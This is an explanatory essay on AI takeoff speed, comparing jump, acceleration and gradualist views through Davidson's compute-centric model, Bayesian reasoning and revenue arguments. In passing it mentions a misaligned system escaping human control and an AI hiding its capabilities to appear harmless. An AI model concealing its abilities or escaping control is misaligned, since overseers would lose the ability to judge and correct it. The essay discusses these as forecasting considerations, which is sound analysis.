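# Gradual AI progress as evidence about a later rapid acceleration: what compute-centric takeoff models predict and which observations could test them

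## Which views of AI takeoff are being compared, and what makes an observation evidence between them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating human cognitive work to far surpassing humans at it. Takeoff speed refers to how long this period lasts, and forecasts range from hours to decades. In a short takeoff, governments get little warning, safety researchers have little time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and whoever is ahead may end up the only one with the technology.

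In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next one possible over decades. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the gradual view in a 2018 essay and debated it with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a quantitative model on similar ideas for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Whether years of steady progress support either side depends on what each side expected beforehand, which the usual labels, "slow" and "fast",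 obscure.

### Continuity and speed

The labels combine the question of whether progress is continuous with the question of how long the transition takes in calendar time. Progress is continuous if a small addition of computing power or research effort brings only a small addition of capability. It can still be fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, yet its growth is just as continuous as that of a quantity that doubles every decade. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes little from one millimetre to the next but skiing down would still be dangerous. He was partly correcting himself, since he had earlier called forecasts like Davidson's "slow". Progress can also be discontinuous without leading to a takeoff, as when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo broke sharply with the trend of earlier Go programs and no takeoff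 followed.

Alexander also drew three graphs of AI capability over time. In the graph with no takeoff, AI doesn't speed up its own development and the field advances at a constant rate. In the gradual one, early systems speed research up a little and later systems speed it up many times over, so the curve steepens without a break. In the sudden one, a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. The gradual curve lies above the sudden one as they climb because AI is already speeding up research, so a "slow" takeoff can arrive earlier than a "fast" one.

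Whether AI progress looks gradual can depend on what is measured. Alexander quotes an exchange about this from comments on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that no one could tell from this trend at which score a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Alexander makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 in one year yields a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 in another transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same.

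Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates a capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI systems improve) from an impact takeoff (how quickly their effect on the world grows), because the two can happen at different speeds. Regulation could keep capable AI out of the economy for decades, or until a misaligned system escaped human control. In the second case, the impact would arrive far more abruptly than the capability had.

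### Three hypotheses

Yudkowsky holds the jump view, in which a new insight or threshold produces a sudden leap in capability with little warning. His main precedent is the human brain. Neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase led to a large change in capability, including mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could release much unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities, so they leave few such gains unexploited.

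Yudkowsky also draws an analogy to nuclear chain reactions. A reaction in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones dies out, while one at 1.001 keeps growing, so a tiny difference in design might separate an AI that runs out of ways to improve itself from one that does not. Christiano replies that mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones. Yudkowsky can accept that, because the gap might be only a month. Alexander mostly sides with Christiano, arguing that someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gentle slope needs positive evidence to believe in a huge cliff just out of view. That seems right as a starting point, but it only puts the burden of proof on those who predict a sudden jump and does not rule one out.

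In the acceleration model, of which Davidson's is the standard example, progress is smooth at first and speeds up sharply once AI does much of AI research. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do themselves, and research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies AI researchers' output. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, automation would be 50% and uplift would be 2.

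Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. His model's median takeoff time is about three years. Davidson lists continuity as an assumption of the model, so a record of smooth progress is consistent with the model but is not one of its results.

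The gradualist view is that AI keeps improving at roughly the pace its inputs allow, because AI's help with research is too weak or too bottlenecked to sustain acceleration. This view is milder than Alexander's graph with no takeoff, since a gradualist can accept that AI makes researchers more productive but doubt that the gain compounds, because large training runs take months, new chips need factories, and discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

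A thought experiment by Alexander shows where gradualists and believers in acceleration disagree. Elon Musk replaces his brain with an equally capable computer that he can edit, and after a year's work he finds an improvement that raises his IQ by one point. The second improvement might take longer, because he has already used the easy one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. His progress slows if the growing difficulty outweighs his growing intelligence. If the reverse is true, each improvement comes sooner than the last, without requiring a jump at any point.

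The economist Matt Clancy is close to the gradualist side. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about AI and growth, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would make economic growth explosive, while his opponent gave 65%. Growth of 20% a year for ten years would count as explosive in that debate, and would produce about as much progress in a decade as ninety years at the twentieth-century rate. Clancy does think growth will very likely speed up. But his estimate is about the whole economy, and AI research could accelerate inside a few companies while the economy lagged behind, so his estimate supports the gradualist view of AI research only indirectly.

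### Christiano's "slow takeoff"

By the definitions used here, Christiano's 2018 "slow takeoff" view belongs with the acceleration model, though it is easily mistaken for gradualism. He expected powerful AI to help build better AI and wrote that this "will lead to runaway growth," but he denied that there would be a break in the curve.

He also proposed a test for whether a takeoff is slow. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for the one-year doubling. Alexander put the current doubling time at around 25 years.

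Davidson restates the test in terms of the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow; Christiano's best guess was about 2. In the historical series Davidson takes from David Roodman, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then had ratios below 2. The research group AI Impacts found a plausible ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution. A fast takeoff by Davidson's definition therefore has at most a very distant precedent in output data. This gives Christiano's view some support if AI will resemble earlier changes in the economy. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%.

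The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. AI could improve gradually and still be a negligible share of the economy until shortly before it became most of it. A reply under the post, apparently from Christiano, works out how quickly AI output would have to grow for that to happen. Suppose AI can replace people in everything, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was barely above 1. Growth in AI output alone therefore nearly doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest. The economy in this example narrowly passes the test, but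 it would fail if AI output grew much faster.

The reply puts the chance of failure at 40–50%, up from 30% when its writer proposed the test. Nearly all of that probability is on worlds close to the boundary between passing and failing. Bottlenecks and the need for human labour alongside AI make passing more likely, while heavy reinvestment of AI labour in AI research makes failure more likely. The writer's probability for true jumps has fallen below 10%. A failed test would therefore only weakly support the jump view. The test only distinguishes between two kinds of explosive future. It doesn't bear on gradualism, because a gradualist need not expect a one-year doubling at any date.

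### When an observation is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact sense in which an observation can favour one hypothesis over another. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the ratio of one's belief in hypothesis A to one's belief in hypothesis B before an observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observation if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An observation is diagnostic between A and B when the factor is far from 1, in either direction. An observation can therefore fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be no evidence for it over a rival that fits equally well.

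Suppose someone assigns each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third, then sees AI take on a little more paid office work every year for five years, with no leap. The probabilities in the third column are invented for the example.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of the five years | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump view | 33% | 0.2 | 11% |
| Acceleration model | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
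| Gradualist view | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |

The Bayes factor between the acceleration model and the jump view is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. Between the acceleration model and the gradualist view it is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the odds stay at 1:1. The probability of the gradualist view rises from 33% to 44%, but this doesn't favor it over the acceleration model, which rises by the same amount. Both gains come from the fall in the probability of the jump view.

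The figure of 0.2 is probably unfair to Yudkowsky. Alexander sums up the two forecasts by saying that Christiano expects steady growth, Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky expects a quiet approach because regulators may keep useful AI off the market, and an AI that meant harm would have reason to hide its capabilities. If the jump view gives the five quiet years a probability of 0.6, the factor against it shrinks from 4 to about 1.3. When he and Christiano looked for predictions that would separate their views, it took them about three months to find a question to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Even then, Yudkowsky thought it only a little more likely than Christiano did.

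The two equal entries of 0.8 apply only to years in which AI does a small part of AI research. In those years, both hypotheses imply growth at about the pace of spending, chips and human ideas. Once AI does much of the research, the acceleration model implies that progress speeds up sharply and the gradualist view implies that it does not, so the same five years of steady progress would count against acceleration.

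## What do compute-centric models predict before and after AI research is automated?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines his estimates of a few quantities that determine how long the acceleration model and the gradualist view predict the same progress, and how abruptly their predictions then diverge. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduces a website where readers can enter their own numbers.

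### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, an arithmetic step that a chip performs. "Software" is the efficiency of training algorithms relative to 2020. If one FLOP in 2025 achieves what ten did in 2020, software is 10.

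Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate growth at about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year over the preceding decade. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing 0.1.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Takeoff time is roughly this gap, measured in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude effective compute grows per year. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, and he considers one to eight plausible.

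Comparisons between AI models suggest that AI would need far more training compute to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude more compute. Language models also looked likely to solve some benchmarks with 10,000 times less training compute than others, and tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do. The difference could be even larger if AI can learn 20% of tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds but needs to train on month-long projects to learn the rest.

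Data on human brain size suggest a narrow gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or 120 points if the pattern holds, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson admits that this is "extrapolating heroically". The argument also puts intelligence on a single scale, although AI is much better at some tasks than at others, which is his main reason for expecting a wide gap. Another argument for a narrow gap is that companies find it hard to automate part of a job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can readily take over a fifth of the work may be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

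Board games are a reason to doubt the narrower estimates. AI Impacts found that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson replies that professionals span a much narrower range than all players, that investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly, and that AI was not helping to write them. His replies are partly persuasive, but the gap remains very uncertain, and only the training requirement for full automation has a larger effect on the model's takeoff time.

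### How research turns into progress

Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, standard in the economics of innovation, in which algorithms and chips improve as research accumulates rather than on a fixed schedule. Each doubling of cumulative research input doubles the output (software or FLOP per dollar) r times, where r is the returns to research.

Suppose r is 1 and researchers have put in 1,000 person-years so far. The next doubling of efficiency takes another 1,000 person-years, and the two after that take 2,000 and 4,000. Steady progress therefore requires ever more research. Davidson's central values for r were about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software.

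Using a running total also delays the effect of increased spending. Davidson assumes that at some point governments and companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and that spending on hardware research then grows by 17% a year instead of about 5%. The running total still takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth.

In the model, AI replaces people on each research task once it can do the task and there are enough chips to run it. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches the equivalent of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10³⁶.

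If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Companies can then run many more AI workers than there were people, but the human half of the work limits total output. Davidson guesses that this bottleneck caps the further gain at a factor of 4. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating 20% would multiply it by about 1.25 to 2.

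Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* applies this structure to hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. Each also has a bottleneck that AI labour cannot remove. Hardware research needs laboratories and equipment, and software research needs physical computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold.

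At every time step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run, how many tasks AI can do as a result, and how much research gets done. It then updates software, chips and spending for the next step. Better software makes the next training run produce more capable AI and lets existing chips run more copies of it.

### What the feedback adds

Davidson's intermediate results show how much AI's help shortens takeoff. His toy model assumes that companies build better AI but use it only for demonstrations. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 8 years. The Full Takeoff Model adds delays and bottlenecks, and predicts a takeoff of about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 years with it.

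The feedback reduces the figure from 12 years to 5, a factor of about 2.5. Comparing 8 years with 5 understates the effect, because the 8-year figure leaves out obstacles that the 5-year figure includes.

Davidson's headline estimate of a three-year takeoff comes from a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. Some draws make full automation easy, which rules out a wide gap, so the median gap shrinks from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff shortens to about 4 years. Other draws make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens the median takeoff to about 3 years.

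The factor of 2.5 is an average over the whole takeoff, and most of the acceleration comes near the end. Spending grows more slowly as companies run into limits on budgets and chips. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, total growth during takeoff averages 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, only 30% more than in the preceding decade, while the contribution from algorithms doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who tracked only total growth could easily miss the faster algorithmic progress.

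The simulations give a wide range of takeoff times. The table also includes Davidson's estimates, which he adjusted using his judgment to account for factors the model omits. All figures are the number of years it takes to go from 20% to 100% automation.

| Percentile | Simulations, whole economy | Simulations, AI research | Davidson, whole economy | Davidson, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
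| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

AI research here means research on both software and hardware. Its automation takes longer to go from 20% to 100% than automation of the wider economy because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already do 40% of those in research. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the economy, instead of 2.9, but the difference is small compared with the spread.

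Davidson's own estimates of how long takeoff will last are more spread out than the simulations in both directions. He allowed for sudden jumps in capability, which the model rules out, and for delays in collecting data and putting AI to use, which it does not include. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimates that even without a jump, takeoff has about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 60% chance of lasting less than five.

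AI's help with research only partly explains the very short takeoffs. In 2022 the largest training run used a tiny fraction of the world's computing power, so that fraction could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude. If the gap is narrow, one company could cross most of it by buying most of a year's output of advanced chips. A takeoff of under a year would therefore not by itself show that AI research had become self-sustaining. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that large training runs before takeoff make such a sudden increase less likely, because they leave less room for further growth.

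By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page, reports that 74% of the simulated takeoffs are slow by this test. Even a takeoff of about three years will usually count as slow.

### Why the early path looks the same with or without feedback

The *Takeoff speeds report* has a simplified version of the equation for software research, without bottlenecks:

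I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

I is the research input in a year, L the number of human researchers, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the share of research tasks that AI does. If f is 0, only people matter, and if f is 1, only AI does. Writing g for a growth rate, and holding f fixed, this becomes:

g(I) = (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

The feedback arises because C is itself software, S, multiplied by physical computing power, P, so that g(C) = g(S) + g(P). When research input grows steadily, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, and software grows r times as fast. Putting these together and solving for the growth of software gives:

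g(S) = r × [(1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(P)] / (1 − r × f)

The denominator represents the loop from better software to more AI labour and back to better software. When f is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the loop adds little to growth. As r × f approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the growth rate rises without limit.

Davidson's inputs show what this means in practice. He has r at 1.25 and human research input growing by 25% a year. Physical computing power grows by about 45% a year on his figures, half from making more chips and half from making better ones. The formula then gives:

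| Share of research done by AI | Growth of software per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no feedback) | 31% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 35% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 39% | 1.8 |
| 25% | 55% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 117% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 390% | 0.2 |
| 80% | no steady rate | keeps falling |

These numbers are too simple to serve as a forecast. They leave out bottlenecks, which would weaken the effect, and the extra gain while AI's share is still rising, which would strengthen it. But they show why early progress is such weak evidence about a later acceleration. At a share of 5%, the doubling time falls from 2.2 years to 2.0. Nobody could detect a change of about 10%, because measurements of the same trend can differ by much more than that. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* cites two estimates of how long algorithms for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, take to double in efficiency.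 OpenAI estimates 16 months and Epoch AI estimates 10.

A gradualist can use the same formula with a lower r. When AI does 5% of the research, the loop raises software growth by 4% if r is 0.7 and by 7% if r is 1.25. At 50% automation, it multiplies growth by 1.5 and 2.7 respectively. At full automation, growth holds steady at about three times its rate without the loop if r is 0.7, but keeps accelerating if r is 1.25. Gradualists and people who expect rapid acceleration can therefore accept the same equations and the same record of progress, yet expect very different growth after AI research is automated.

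The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that growth in AI's contribution overtakes growth in human research effort when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Davidson thinks about 35% is more realistic once bottlenecks are included. Below that level, progress depends mostly on hiring and spending.

The full simulations show the same shape. Davidson reports the median doubling time of three quantities at different distances from full automation, in years:

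| Years before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

From ten years out to five years out, software progress speeds up by only about a fifth. Its speed then doubles over the next three years and increases sixfold in the year after that. In the model, the doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to 8 while software progress has barely sped up. In reality this economic signal would probably come later, because the model assumes that companies adopt AI as soon as it is useful, and Davidson himself says that these growth rates are too high.

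The length of the quiet period also depends on the gap. If full automation is equally hard in two scenarios, AI starts helping with research earlier in the one with the wider gap, so takeoff is slower but full automation arrives sooner. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years. Progress therefore looks ordinary for longest in the scenarios with the most abrupt takeoffs.

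### Which inputs are out of date

Davidson chose his inputs in 2022 and early 2023. He cited estimates of AI revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, and inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, since 1% would be worth about $500 billion. In August 2026 the Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and Reuters reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic. Together, these two companies exceed the top of his range for the whole industry. By his conversion, their revenue corresponds to about 0.2% of tasks, though customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for it.

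Investment has departed further from the model. Davidson expected a rush of spending to begin when AI could automate about 6% of tasks, which happens in 2036 or 2037 in the median run of the *Monte Carlo analysis*. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of that is for AI, but it looks like the rush he described, at a much lower level of automation. Some of the spending growth he expected during takeoff has therefore happened before it, which brings capable AI closer but leaves less room for a sudden increase in the size of training runs later.

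The training requirement is the most important of these inputs. Davidson's median for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴. He started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the requirement for AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, partly by comparison with biological systems. Its median was 10³⁵, and Davidson added one order of magnitude because AI that can do all cognitive tasks is harder to build. If effective compute has kept growing by one order of magnitude a year, the largest runs are now near 10²⁹, about three orders of magnitude short of his threshold for 20% automation. With the model's default settings, AI does not automate even 1% of tasks until around 2029.

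Davidson also ran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹, which moved the median year of full automation from 2043 to 2033 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. He was also cautious about algorithms, assuming that software for general AI doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years when most measurements in particular fields gave one to two. A faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer. These corrections change the model's dates a great deal but not the shape of the path, which comes from the equations.

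### The AI Futures Project's model

Later models differ mainly in how they measure progress toward automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the models that the forecasting group used for its scenario *AI 2027*. The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, up to a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then automates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Finally, it improves itself until it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

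For the years before the Automated Coder, the model relies heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The group now expects AI to speed up research less during those years than it previously forecast. Largely for that reason, it forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than it did with its previous model. This brings the acceleration model's near-term forecast closer to the gradualist one, so early progress is even less useful for choosing between them. In its April 2026 quarterly update, the group estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

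In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, critiques the AI Futures Model and offers a simpler alternative. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and singles out the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

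That sensitivity affects both the predicted date and how the evidence should be interpreted. If each doubling is easier than the one before, the time horizon curves upwards even when AI contributes nothing to research, and an observer might mistake that curve for the start of the feedback loop. METR's own model, which has only eight parameters, still reaches 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, so the prediction of near-complete automation within a decade doesn't depend on the larger model's complexity.

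### Models of what follows automation, and of the economy

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, models only the period after AI can do all AI research. It holds computing power fixed to isolate the effect of software improvements. The results depend on how much full automation initially speeds up research, on the returns to research, and on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

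The forecast barely covers the years before AI research is automated. It uses the recent pace of progress only as a unit of measurement, so another decade of smooth progress would delay the predicted explosion without making it smaller. The result falls between the gradualist view and more extreme forecasts. Three years of progress in one year would be a dramatic acceleration, but it would end when software approached its limits.

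GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, is a model of the whole economy. As in the Full Takeoff Model, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. But Davidson assumes how quickly investment will grow, while GATE calculates how much an economy that foresaw the benefits of automation would choose to invest. In GATE's main feedback loop, automation makes the economy larger, and part of the gain pays for more chips and research.

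GATE predicts that before widespread automation, investment will rise far above what companies now spend, and economic growth will then speed up while AI still does only part of the work. The economy would therefore show signs of takeoff well before full automation, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's model everything of interest happens afterwards. But GATE assumes that investors have foresight that real investors lack. If spending stays below GATE's forecast, investors may doubt that automation is coming, or they may be unable to borrow enough or build quickly enough. Low spending would count against acceleration only if it resulted from investors' doubt.

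## How far should years of smooth progress move belief?

In compute-centric models, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has little effect on software progress until AI does a good part of that research. Several years of smooth progress should therefore barely change how likely we think a later rapid acceleration is.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. Software efficiency has been tripling each year, and a gradualist expects that to continue. Someone who expects acceleration thinks AI will multiply the yearly growth rate by the square root of research uplift, the factor by which AI increases researchers' output. The square root is a crude allowance for bottlenecks. Experiments need chips as well as people, so when AI doubles researchers' output, the growth rate rises by only 41%. Over four years, AI raises researchers' output by 2%, then 5%,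 10% and 30%.

Growth rates are easiest to compare in natural logarithms, where a tripling is ln 3, or about 1.10. In the fourth year, the believer in acceleration expects growth of 1.10 × √1.3, or about 1.25, which is 0.15 more than the gradualist expects. Suppose each year's measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A true tripling would then appear as an improvement of between 1.8-fold and 4.9-fold about two thirds of the time.

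If x is the growth measured in one year, the Bayes factor in favour of acceleration is given by:

ln(Bayes factor) = [(x − gradualist prediction)² − (x − acceleration prediction)²] / (2 × error²)

If acceleration is true, this expression has an average value of d² / (2 × error²), where d is the difference between the two predictions. For the fourth year that is 0.154² / 0.5, or 0.047, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.047, or 1.05. This is the expected Bayes factor in the table. The measured factor is equally likely to be higher or lower. If the errors in different years are independent, the yearly factors multiply.

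| Year | Uplift | Gradualist prediction | Acceleration prediction | Expected Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 3-fold | 3.03-fold | 1.0002 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3-fold | 3.08-fold | 1.001 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 3-fold | 3.17-fold | 1.006 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 3-fold | 3.50-fold | 1.05 |
| 1 to 4 together | | 81-fold | 104-fold | 1.06 |
| 5 | 2 | 3-fold | 4.7-fold | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3-fold | 11.7-fold | 40 |

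Someone who initially gave acceleration a 50% chance would typically raise that to 51% after four years if the acceleration hypothesis were true. If measured growth were perfectly flat instead, they would lower it to 49%.

Luck has a much larger effect than either of these changes. Even if acceleration is true, there is a 43% chance that the four measurements taken together will favour gradualism. More years of measurements would hardly help if uplift stayed at 1.05, because the expected factor would take about 470 years to reach 2.

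In the fifth year, AI doubles researchers' output, and the expected factor for that year alone is 1.5. In the sixth, AI multiplies their output by five, and the factor is 40. Belief in acceleration typically rises from 51% to 62% after the fifth year and to 98% after the sixth. By then software is improving almost twelvefold a year, so strong evidence arrives only when the acceleration is well under way.

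### How much depends on the measurement error

The evidence depends on the square of the error, so halving the error makes the logarithm of the Bayes factor four times as large.

| Error (natural logs) | Years 1 to 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5.2 | 2.6 million |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 31,000 | over 10⁴⁰ |

The largest numbers hold only if the method of measurement works as intended, and even a 1% chance that it is badly broken would keep the factor to around 100. The first column is more informative. The first four years would move belief much only if the error were 0.1, and real measurements are unlikely to be that good. OpenAI's estimate of algorithmic progress on ImageNet has a doubling time of 16 months and Epoch AI's has one of 10 months, a difference of 0.31 natural logs a year. An error of that size would give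 a factor of about 1.15 for the first four years.

The example also overstates the strength of the evidence by assuming that both sides know the starting rate. If they have to estimate it from the same four years, a slightly higher constant rate can explain most of the progress that acceleration would add, and the expected factor falls from 1.06 to about 1.03. An error that affects every year equally, such as a benchmark that exaggerates all progress, weakens the evidence in a similar way.

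The calculation also assumes that both sides know in advance when uplift will arrive, which nobody does. Suppose the believer in acceleration gives only a 25% chance that uplift will follow this six-year schedule, and otherwise expects it later, with flat growth until then. If growth follows the accelerating path exactly, the six years favour acceleration by a factor of about 17. If growth stays exactly flat, they count against it by a factor of only 1.3, because the believer mostly expected flat growth anyway. The lack of a surge is therefore weak evidence against acceleration unless those who expect one commit to a date.

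### Christiano's argument from revenue

Smooth progress can do more to distinguish the acceleration model from the jump view. Christiano gave figures for this contrast in early 2023 in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. By "slow takeoff" he meant that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the fast view they would earn less, but its supporters did not say how much less, so Christiano supplied a range for them. It ran from $10 million a year, which he compared to ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below the slow view's figure.

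He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over the six orders of magnitude in that range, so each tenfold increase in revenue gets one sixth. If AI revenue passes some level without a takeoff, this rules out the versions of the fast view in which takeoff starts below that level. It doesn't count against the slow view, which requires revenue to pass through every level on the way up. The Bayes factor in favour of the slow view is therefore 1 divided by the share of the range still ahead.

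Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That covers two of the six orders of magnitude and leaves two-thirds of them, so the factor was 1 / (2/3), or 3/2. The factor would be 2 at $10 billion and 3 at $100 billion. He thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, possibly sooner.

Revenue grew faster than that. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of more than $105 billion a year, which puts the factor against the fast view at just over 3. Someone who began with even odds between the two views would now give the fast one about 25%. The hundredfold growth since 2023 contributes a factor of only 2, and the growth to the first $1 billion contributes the rest. Another tenfold increase, to about $1 trillion, would double the factor to 6.

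Christiano noted that revenue depends on accounting, for example on whether a company sells AI services or uses them itself, and suggested that cost might be a more robust measure. He also admitted that, before a takeoff happens, this type of evidence can only count against the fast view. If Alice expects the world to end at time 1 and Bob expects it to end at a random moment between 0 and 1, each moment that the world doesn't end makes Bob's view less likely. Christiano considered this an unavoidable result of what the two views predict. He is right, and the same reasoning explains why flat growth in the example above was such weak evidence against an acceleration with no predicted date.

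### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied that his view does not imply any such prediction. He thought takeoff would probably be fast, with less than two years between when it is widely known how artificial general intelligence (AGI) algorithms can work and an intelligence explosion. But he did not think large language models were early versions of AGI, so he did not count their revenue as revenue from early AGI.

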